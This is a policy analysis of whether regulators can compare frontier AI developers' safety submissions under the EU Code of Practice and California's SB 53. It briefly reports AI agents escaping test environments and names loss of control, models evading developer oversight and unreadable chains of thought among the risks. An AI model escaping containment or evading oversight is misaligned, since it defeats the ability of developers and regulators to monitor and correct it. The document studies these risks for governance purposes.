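# Can Regulators Compare Frontier AI Developers' Safety Submissions? Formats, Risk Categories and Thresholds under the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

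## What do developers submit, and what does comparing it require?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, program and answer expert questions across many fields. A small number of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since August 2025 in the European Union, and since January 2026 in California, the law has required these companies to describe how they identify and control the severe risks their models may pose, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that no human directs. The companies publish some of these descriptions and submit others confidentially to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, or to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

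California and the EU set different thresholds for frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU sets a lower computing threshold and can also designate individual models below it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals.

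### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

Both regimes build on safety frameworks, which developers first wrote voluntarily. A safety framework states which severe harms a developer watches for, what level of ability would make a model dangerous, and what the developer will do when a model reaches that level. If tests show that a model has reached it, certain safeguards must be in place before release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

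Developers write safety frameworks in advance because they do not choose a general-purpose model's abilities one at a time. They train it broadly and then test what it can do, and the tests are not always conclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that has already decided what to do in that situation does not have to decide while a finished, expensive model awaits release. Publishing the decision also lets outsiders hold the company to it.

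At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 20 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks and to assess and reduce their models' risks. No authority could enforce these promises, and each company set its own thresholds.

The EU made the practice a duty through its AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and harmful manipulation among its examples. The Act gives little detail on how to assess and mitigate these risks. That detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety and security chapter was produced by working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua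 Bengio and Marietje Schaake.

A company that signs the code must have a framework with set contents. It has to describe and justify:

- the points in a model's development at which the company runs lighter tests
- the "systemic risk tiers", which are the company's own thresholds, and how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable

The document must also outline the safeguards that each tier would require and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. Finally, it must state who in the company is responsible for each risk, what say outsiders such as governments have in the decision to proceed, and how the company updates the document.

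Signing the code is voluntary, and the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, when its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote in a post quoted by ITPro that the code included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". A company that hasn't signed must still meet the Act's duties, but it may do so with documents of a different design, which could make them harder to compare with signatories' reports.

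California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new law left out SB 1047's yearly independent audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The legislature explained in its findings that the major developers already published frameworks, but their reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", so the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". These findings are not binding, however, and the operative sections of SB 53 leave each developer to define its own thresholds.

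The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. In the year between, the Office received information from providers and held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as technical compliance dialogues. It can now also demand documents, request access to a model for its own tests, order a provider to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025) and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation.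 No series of mandatory submissions can therefore start before August 2025, and for some older models the European series may not start until 2027.

### Who receives what

Besides its framework, a signatory of the EU code must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, justifying its judgment that the model's risks are acceptable. SB 53 has no direct equivalent to this report, but it requires a public transparency report at each release. The transparency report may be part of a system card, the document developers already publish to describe a new model's tests and safeguards.

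| Recipient | Under the EU code | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Framework and Model Report, unredacted; reports of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Cal OES | Nothing | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use |
| The public | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Framework and transparency report, with redactions |

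The AI Office is in the best position of the three. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows redactions in a Model Report only where national security law requires them, and the Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on sale. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. Companies must submit a new or updated framework within five business days of approving it internally.

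Cal OES receives much less. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lists two kinds of confidential submission: incident reports, and periodic summaries of the catastrophic risk from a developer's in-house use of its own models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells Cal OES of another reasonable schedule. The act does not require developers to send Cal OES an unredacted framework. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the original for five years, but has no standing duty to hand it over.

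Whether two developers can be compared depends partly on who is comparing them. A researcher might have two system cards, an official in Sacramento two short summaries, and an official in Brussels two complete Model Reports. The Brussels official may still succeed where the researcher fails. But because the AI Office must treat what it receives as confidential, outsiders may be unable to check its comparison.

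### Why a regulator would want to compare

Officials can apply much of both regimes to one company at a time, without comparing it with its competitors. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, and the state can judge compliance from that framework and the facts about that developer.

Other provisions require comparison. The code asks signatories for "state-of-the-art" model evaluations, and its glossary defines best practice by what providers of the models it covers accept among themselves. An official who has read only one company's report cannot tell whether its methods meet that standard. The code also exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, so applying the exemption means comparing two models, often from different companies. In California, the Department of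 Technology must advise each year on whether the legal definition of a frontier model still fits models at the frontier, which it can hardly do without some idea of how the leading models compare.

Comparing submissions also has practical uses, such as spotting outliers. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office is enforcing against definitions that are "not easily comparable". It proposes a public list of the judgment calls in a model's development, so that officials could see where companies cluster and which stand apart. Standing apart is not in itself a fault, since the company with the strictest threshold is also an outlier. Finding that company may be as useful as finding the laxest, because officials could then ask what it knows.

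A regulator would also like to track how a dangerous ability spreads through the industry. When one developer reports that a model has become good at breaking into computer systems, that developer's safeguards protect the public only as long as other models lack the same ability or have similar safeguards. The AI Office has begun to look at the field as a whole. On 16 November 2026, it presented a stocktaking of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

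Separate reports do not by themselves give regulators an overall view. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen made this point about incidents in November 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she told journalists the Commission had received the companies' incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office therefore asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She also said that the companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, and better comparison would not solve that problem.

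Judging whether one developer's safeguards lag behind another's requires a reliable comparison of their models' capabilities. Suppose one developer restricts its model's most dangerous functions to vetted users, while another only filters its model's outputs. If the two models are about equally dangerous, the regulator can fault the second developer for its weaker safeguards. If the second model is much less capable, lighter safeguards may be reasonable.

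### What "comparable" means

Two submissions can resemble each other in some respects and not in others, so it helps to break the word into four questions:

1. Do the two submissions have the same headings?
2. Do they cover the same risk categories, that is, do they group possible harms in the same way?
3. Do their thresholds lie at the same level of danger?
4. Did the two developers measure their models in the same way?

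The order matters. Suppose two growers each hang a thermometer in a greenhouse and send an inspector a weekly note. The first thermometer is in Celsius, with a red line at 35 degrees. The second is in Fahrenheit, with a red line at 86 degrees (30°C). One afternoon both greenhouses are at 32°C. The first grower reports that the temperature is below the red line, and the second reports that it is above. An inspector who reads only the notes would conclude that the second greenhouse is hotter, though both are the same temperature.

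To compare two developers' submissions, a regulator first needs both to address the same risk. It then needs to check that they define that risk the same way, because two developers can use one category name for different things. Once the definitions match, the regulator can put the thresholds on a common scale and see how far apart they are. It can then check whether the developers tested under different conditions, which would account for part of any remaining difference in their results. Matching the test conditions first would still leave the results on different scales.

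Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability during testing with good prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation will get a low score even from a capable model.

Developers' thresholds are harder to compare than temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Those scales have a standard conversion, but companies that each define their own thresholds have no reason to supply one. The AI Office could avoid some of this difficulty by using its power to test models itself. But the European Commission describes dialogue with providers as its first choice and its formal powers as a reserve for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office will therefore ordinarily work from what the companies submit.

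Tracking one developer over time is in some ways easier than comparing developers at one date. If a grower reports greenhouse temperatures of 28, 30 and 32 degrees in successive weeks, an inspector can see that the greenhouse is warming without knowing how to convert the readings to the scale another grower uses. The readings need only come from the same instrument in the same place. Similarly, a regulator might be able to follow one developer's models from release to release and still be unable to rank that developer against another.

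A developer's successive results stop being directly comparable when it changes its tests or moves its thresholds. Both regimes require some notice of changes. The code requires a changelog with a version number and date for each update of a framework or Model Report, and SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A regulator can learn from these documents that the tests or thresholds have changed, and perhaps why, but the developer need not explain how to interpret old results under the new ones.

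Tracking an ability across the industry requires comparing companies with one another and over time, but companies report at different times. They submit Model Reports when their models go on sale, and the code requires a new report at least every six months only for a company's most capable models, with exceptions. Officials comparing two companies will therefore often have one recent report and one that is several months old. If one company's March report shows a weaker model than another's August report, the gap may reflect only five months of progress.

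## What does an EU Model Report contain?

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the contents of a Model Report in Measures 7.1 to 7.5. Measure 7.6 covers updates and Measure 7.7 covers delivery. Companies send the report through EU SEND, a platform that keeps submissions confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Few companies have to write a Model Report. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole code, but the safety chapter concerns only the small number that provide the most advanced models. The AI developer xAI signed only that chapter.

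The Commission's page on the code has no template for the Model Report, so each company designs its own document, and the code's measures are the closest thing to a form. The Commission has produced forms for some related duties. The code's transparency chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents, with fields that follow the code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission said the template would make reporting more consistent, as MLex (2025) reported. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for deciding who inside a company answers for which risk.

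| Part of the report | What every signatory must supply | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Model description | Architecture, training, abilities, versions on sale, intended behaviour | How much detail a "high-level" description needs |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, what would change that, how the company reached its decision | The standard of acceptability and the safety margin |
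| 7.3 Risk analysis and safeguards | The four specified risks, all relevant test results, at least five random samples per test, safeguards and their limits | Any further risks, the tests, the form of the risk estimate |
| 7.4 External reports | Available reports from independent evaluators, or the reason there are none | Which qualified evaluators to use |
| 7.5 Changes in the risk landscape | What the AI Office needs to know about how the model changes the risks | Which changes matter enough to report |

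### Describing the model

Under Measure 7.1, the company outlines how it built the model, what data it used, what the model can do and what it tends to do. It describes each version on sale and how the versions' risks and safeguards differ. It must also set out how it wants the model to behave, including which principles take priority and which topics the model should refuse, and provide the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything).

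Officials can compare some parts of Model Reports directly. For example, they can use two companies' lists of refused topics to see where one company refuses requests that the other allows. The description of the model's capabilities is less useful for comparison, because a company has to explain only how the model differs from others that it has itself put on the market, not from competitors' models.

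Measure 7.5 covers developments that matter beyond the model being reported. The code's examples include a cheaper way to train powerful models, a design that gets much more out of the same computing power, and a loss of legibility in the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before answering and that developers read for signs of trouble. The AI Office would want to know about a new training method or design before other companies discover it too. Since each company judges which of its discoveries are material, one report may have several pages on this subject and another a paragraph, even if the two companies made similar advances.

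### The risks that every report covers

Four systemic risks must appear in every Model Report. Samwald and colleagues call them the specified systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model helps to cause an attack or accident with such weapons or materials, for example by making them much easier for a malicious person to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
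- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

A regulator can therefore expect every full report to include a chapter on cyber offence. This is an improvement on purely voluntary frameworks, under which a company could leave a subject out.

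However, the definitions contain no quantities. A model falls under the cyber risk if it "significantly" lowers the barriers for attackers, and each company decides what that means in its own tests. Each company also writes its own risk scenarios, or accounts of how a harm might happen, and the code requires only that their number and detail be appropriate. One company might study a criminal gang attacking hospitals while another studies a hostile state attacking a power grid, and both would report the results under cyber offence.

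Beyond the four, a company has to look for other systemic risks its model may pose. It starts from five broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, threats to privacy and the concentration of power. The company then keeps the risks that meet the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk, which requires them to be specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Two careful companies could end up with different lists. If a risk appears in only one of two reports, an official has to find out whether the other company's model doesn't pose it or that company judged it too small to count.

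### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Under Measure 7.2, a Model Report includes a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable. The company sets the standard for acceptable risk itself, through the systemic risk tiers in its framework, so an official needs the framework to understand the Model Report.

Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and based on what the model can do, although a company may add other factors, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. For each risk, at least one tier must lie above the level that the model has reached. The code doesn't specify how many tiers a company needs or how dangerous a model should be at each one. For risks outside the specified four, a company may use another criterion if tiers don't suit the risk.

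A company whose model reaches its highest tier must define a higher one, so every compliant report will describe a model that is still below some tier. An official therefore learns very little from the statement that a model "has not reached the highest tier" without knowing where that tier lies.

A company must also build in a safety margin to allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the tests, that the tests failed to bring out its full ability, or that users will get around the safeguards. The code doesn't specify the margin's size or unit. One company might treat any model that scores within ten points of a tier as having reached it, while another might choose a cautious tier and count that as its margin. Measure 7.2 requires both to give details, so the AI Office can at least see what each has done.

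The decision may also depend on what competitors do. Some frameworks contain what the industry calls "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company considers proceeding because a rival has released a potentially unsafe system. Signatories discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026 at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office told them to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Two companies with identical tiers and equally dangerous models could still reach different decisions if one of them relied on such a clause.

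### Three estimates of one risk

The company must estimate the probability and severity of each risk. Measure 3.4 lets it use words, numbers or a mixture of the two. Examples from Samwald and colleagues include a single word such as "moderate", a pair of verbal ratings for probability and impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

In an invented example, three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each estimate the risk that criminals will use their newest model for a major cyberattack on European hospitals within a year.

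- Alder writes "moderate".
- Birch writes "unlikely × high impact".
- Cedar writes "1–3% × EUR 1–5 billion".

All three estimates follow forms that the code gives as examples, so all three developers have met the requirement on format.

Only Cedar's estimate lets an official calculate an expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its cost. The expected loss ranges from EUR 10 million (1% of EUR 1 billion) to EUR 150 million (3% of EUR 5 billion).

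To do the same for Birch, the official would have to know how Birch defines its terms. Suppose "unlikely" covers any probability up to 10%, and "high impact" covers any damage from EUR 100 million to EUR 10 billion. Birch's expected loss could then be anything from almost nothing to EUR 1 billion, a range that contains all of Cedar's. If "unlikely" instead means less than one in a thousand, Birch's expected loss is at most EUR 10 million, which would make its model no riskier than Cedar's. The official therefore can't rank the three developers. Birch's place depends on a definition it might not have written down, and Alder's answer is even harder to use, because "moderate" could describe either a likely minor harm or an unlikely disaster.

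Even if all three gave numbers, the official would still have some difficulty comparing them. The top of Cedar's range is 15 times the bottom, so another developer's range could easily overlap with it. The developers might also have considered different attacks or different periods. Measure 3.4 doesn't specify a period, and a 3% chance over one year is much more serious than a 3% chance over ten.

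It is also reasonable to let companies describe risk in words. Nobody has good statistics on how often AI models cause disasters, so a percentage may be little more than a guess. A developer that writes "moderate" after careful work may know more than one that writes "1–3%" after an afternoon's discussion. But a verbal scale can still have published definitions. If Alder said which probabilities and amounts of damage it counts as "moderate", it could remain cautious and an official could compare its answer with Cedar's.

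If most companies gave numerical estimates, the AI Office might argue that a single word no longer met the code's requirement for "state-of-the-art" methods of estimation. That argument would be hard to win while the code itself lists "moderate" as an example. The European Commission has also told signatories, in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), that its enforcement will focus on whether they adhere to the code, so in practice they can use whatever latitude it allows.

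Measure 7.3 requires each report to compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. If a developer rates its model "moderate" in the first case and "critical" in the second, it is relying heavily on its safeguards, and the AI Office knows to examine them closely. Officials can make this comparison for every developer, even when the ratings are in words, without converting one developer's scale to another's.

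### Test results and samples

Test results are the most closely specified part of the report. A company has to include all results that bear on the model's systemic risks. For each test, it describes the tasks, how it scored the answers and how it drew out the model's abilities. It compares the scores across model versions and test conditions, and with human performance where that applies.

The report must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A score alone may not show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, because it refused to help, or because the testing software broke, and the samples can help officials tell these cases apart.

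Five samples will usually reveal a common problem but will often miss a rarer one. If a fault spoiled half of the runs in a test, the chance that five random samples would all look normal is about 3% (0.5^5). If it spoiled one run in ten, the chance is about 59% (0.9^5), and with 50 samples that would fall to about 0.5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the code requires the company to send a sufficiently large number.

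Companies choose their own tests. The code doesn't name any test that every company must run, and the same wording applies whether a company builds its own tests or uses public ones. Its examples include question sets, simulations, attempts by testers to make the model misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Testers must work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the attackers the company has in mind would, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

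In biology, for example, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that officials can't easily compare companies' risk evaluations because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that companies have mostly tested for ordinary public release and have paid less consistent attention to arrangements such as trusted access programmes, which let selected users do more with a model than the public can. Two reports could therefore contain equally thorough tests of the public versions while only one covered the version for selected users.

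As a partial check, a company must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model qualifies for an exemption or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. The evaluators may not depend on the company financially or fall under its control. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on who qualifies. Measure 7.4 requires the company to attach the evaluators' available reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and to explain its choice of evaluator. The AI Office's first formal information requests covered these external evaluations, among other subjects, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

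If one evaluator tested several companies' models in the same way, the AI Office could compare the results directly, but the code doesn't require companies to share an evaluator. A company that finds no evaluator must still complete the rest of the assessment and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A test result also depends on choices that the score doesn't show, such as when to stop testing and which findings to treat as conclusive. Martino Lena objects that nothing compels companies to disclose these choices as decisions, which is only partly true of signatories. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to be able to justify their methods, so that they can show both to the AI Office on request. Lena's objection does hold for much of the Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must explain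 how the company decided to proceed, but the smaller decisions can stay in the company's files, spread over several places, until an official asks for them.

### Why some reports are thinner than others

Several provisions let companies shorten their reports or delay parts of them. Each has a sensible purpose, but together they allow reports on similar models to differ greatly in length and content.

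A company may write a single report for several models if the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others. This suits a family of models that share their training. An official who wants to compare one model in the family with a competitor's must first separate its results from those of the other models.

A company may also refer to documents that it has already sent to the AI Office instead of repeating them. The Office loses no information this way, but it has to piece together what the company knew about a model from filings of different dates, some of which may describe an earlier state of the model or its safeguards.

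Smaller firms are allowed to give less detail where their size and capacity make this necessary. A short report from a small firm may therefore reflect either a light assessment or a thorough one that the firm lacked the staff to write up in full.

The exemption for a "similarly safe or safer model" removes more. Suppose a company sells a large model and then releases a smaller, cheaper version of it. If the company has already assessed the large model and found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report, the large model can serve as a "safe reference model". The smaller version then counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if it meets these conditions:

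- the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about
- the smaller version scores no higher than the large one on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk
- the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk

The company must still send a Model Report that justifies its use of the exemption. But it does not have to bring in independent evaluators or publish a summary of the report, and if the exemption covers every systemic risk it has identified, it does not have to update the report every six months.

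Reports that rely on this exemption are hard to compare because each company picks its own reference model. The company must know a great deal about that model, including its design and safeguards, and the code presumes that it knows enough about any model it built itself. Any model on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can also qualify, even if the company never assessed it under the code, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Two companies could each describe a new model as similarly safe, one comparing it with a weak 2024 model and the other with a much stronger 2026 model. Officials would have to compare the two reference models before they could compare the new ones.

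Reports may also differ temporarily because a company can send an interim report first. That report has to contain only the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and the changes in the risk landscape (Measure 7.5). For up to three weeks, the AI Office might have test results from one company and, from another, only an argument that its model is safe.

The public summaries contain even less, because companies remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Measure 10.2 requires a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and a company can reasonably argue that a summary would do neither. Outsiders may therefore find a summary for one company's model and none for a competitor's, and they can't tell from this which company gave the AI Office more information.

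### Following one company over time

The provisions work better for tracking a single company. Measure 7.6 requires a company to issue a new version of its report whenever it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Reasons could include a serious incident, new tools that make the model more capable, or a discovery that the old tests predicted real behaviour poorly. If the company itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on sale.

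A company must update the reports for its most capable models every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. Besides the exemption for similarly safe models, it can skip an update only if the model hasn't changed since the last report or if a more capable model will go on sale in less than a month. The updated report covers all the subjects of Measures 7.1 to 7.5 again, based on a full new assessment, and includes a changelog explaining what the company altered and why. An official reading successive reports from one company will therefore find the same headings and an explanation of the changes.

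The reports also contain predictions that officials can check later. Each company broadly describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ in their abilities. Its framework also includes an estimate of when it will go beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, which may be a range of dates or a probability distribution and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. If a company predicted in January that it would reach its next cyber tier in two years and reached it in June, the AI Office would learn that the model had improved faster than its developer expected.

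The code makes companies likely to change their tests, which would interrupt such a series. They must use "state-of-the-art" evaluations, and a material improvement in testing methods is one of the code's grounds for updating a report. If a company's March report gives a score of 60% on one cyber test and its September report gives 45% on a harder one, the model may have become more capable, less capable or neither. The company could settle the question by running both tests on the same version of the model, but Measure 7.6 doesn't require it to.

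## What does SB 53 make developers disclose?

Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) describes the act as the nation's first "standardized safety disclosure framework". The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) call for mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting.

SB 53 makes reporting mandatory. A large developer that fails to publish a required document faces a civil penalty, which only the state attorney general can seek. The act also promotes objectivity to some extent by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. It does much less to standardize reports. It lists the subjects that a developer must cover in a public framework, in a public transparency report for each model, and in confidential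 summaries for Cal OES, but the developer decides nearly everything else, including how long the documents are and how it measures risk.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

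- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Because the definition contains numbers, two developers in California at least start from the same size of harm. But it puts no number on how likely the harm has to be, so one developer might regard a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths as "material" and another might not.

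The condition about human oversight can also be read in different ways. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital network and 60 patients die. The attack clearly falls under the definition if they gave the model a target and left it to work alone, but it fits none of the three kinds of conduct very well if they directed every step. A developer could therefore leave human-directed hacking out of its California documents and argue that it had complied. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have published cover cyber offence more generally.

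The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model), such as a textbook. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Falls in share prices don't count as property damage.

### The published framework

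Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework. In it, a developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
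5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that all of this happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

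Under the second item, the developer chooses how many thresholds to set, where to set them, and which tests show that a model has reached one. The fifth doesn't clearly require a developer to use third parties, since a company could describe an approach that relies on them only occasionally.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rated SB 53 against ten principles for AI governance and gave it no score higher than "partial". It objects mainly that the act does not require a particular method of assessment, an independent audit or red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The principles are ambitious, and any law that relies on disclosure would score poorly on several of them. The analysis concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", which is slightly unfair because the act legally requires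 developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

This gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A company that promises to keep some failure rate below 5% breaks its promise at 6%, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. The law doesn't reward the more precise promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) also points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

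SB 53 lets developers decide how precise their frameworks are, and xAI's two frameworks differ sharply in precision. xAI (2025) included numerical limits for releasing a model, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. xAI (2026), published six months later, has none. The newer framework follows the structure and vocabulary of the EU code, so the change may have nothing to do with legal exposure in California. Whatever the reason, the newer framework is less useful for comparing xAI with its competitors.

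### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. The report must contain seven basic facts:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it can produce, such as text or images
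- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

These facts are easy to compare, but they reveal almost nothing about how dangerous a model is. A developer that trains a very capable model but falls below the act's revenue threshold does not have to publish a framework or an account of the model's risks, even if the model is as dangerous as one from a much richer company.

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The act doesn't define a summary. Suppose that Alder, one of the invented developers from the EU example, publishes this:

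> We assessed the model under our framework. It did not reach any of our thresholds. One outside firm ran some of the tests. We applied our standard safeguards.

Alder has touched on all four subjects in four sentences. The attorney general might argue that this has too little detail to count as a summary, but the act sets no minimum. Birch might publish fifty pages of test results and describe each test. A reader could learn a lot about Birch's model but still couldn't tell whether Alder's was safer.

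Letting developers put all this in a system card saves them from writing the same thing twice, and a good system card explains the results better than a separate legal form would. But the required information then has no fixed place. One company may put it under a single heading, while another spreads it over several chapters and mixes it with results that the law doesn't require. Someone comparing third-party testing across companies has to search each document and can't be sure that an item they didn't find was left out.

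Companies can also differ in how often they publish. Because each developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, the same improvement could lead to a report from one company and none from another. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, sets two conditions for reassessing a new version of a model. The version must have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google must believe that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. A company that adopted only the first condition would reassess more often and might produce a longer series of results, which would make its models' progress easier to follow.

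The act doesn't require a transparency report for a model that a company uses only in-house or shares with outsiders mainly for development or testing. The public may therefore learn nothing about a company's most capable model while the company keeps it in-house.

### Redactions and omissions

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the purpose of the redaction allows. xAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it might give unredacted versions to vetted outside testers or government agencies "as necessities dictate", which leaves the decision with xAI.

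The grounds for redaction are reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model failed a biological weapons test could help someone build such a weapon. But readers would need the same details, such as the tasks, prompts and exact scores, to judge whether two companies' tests were equally hard. The AI Office gets these details, while Californian officials have no routine access to them.

A redaction shows the reader that something is missing. A developer can avoid showing even this by writing a shorter summary, because the redaction rules cover only information removed from a document, not information left out from the start. A company that writes in detail and then blacks out a paragraph may therefore look more secretive than one that writes two lines, even if their test results are equally secret.

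### The confidential summaries

The third kind of document summarizes risks from a company's use of its own models, for example to write code or do AI research. The usual schedule is every three months, but a developer can choose another without Cal OES's approval, so two companies' summaries may cover different periods.

The act also doesn't specify what the summary must contain. Developers don't have to name the model or say how they use it, how many employees have access or which tests they ran.

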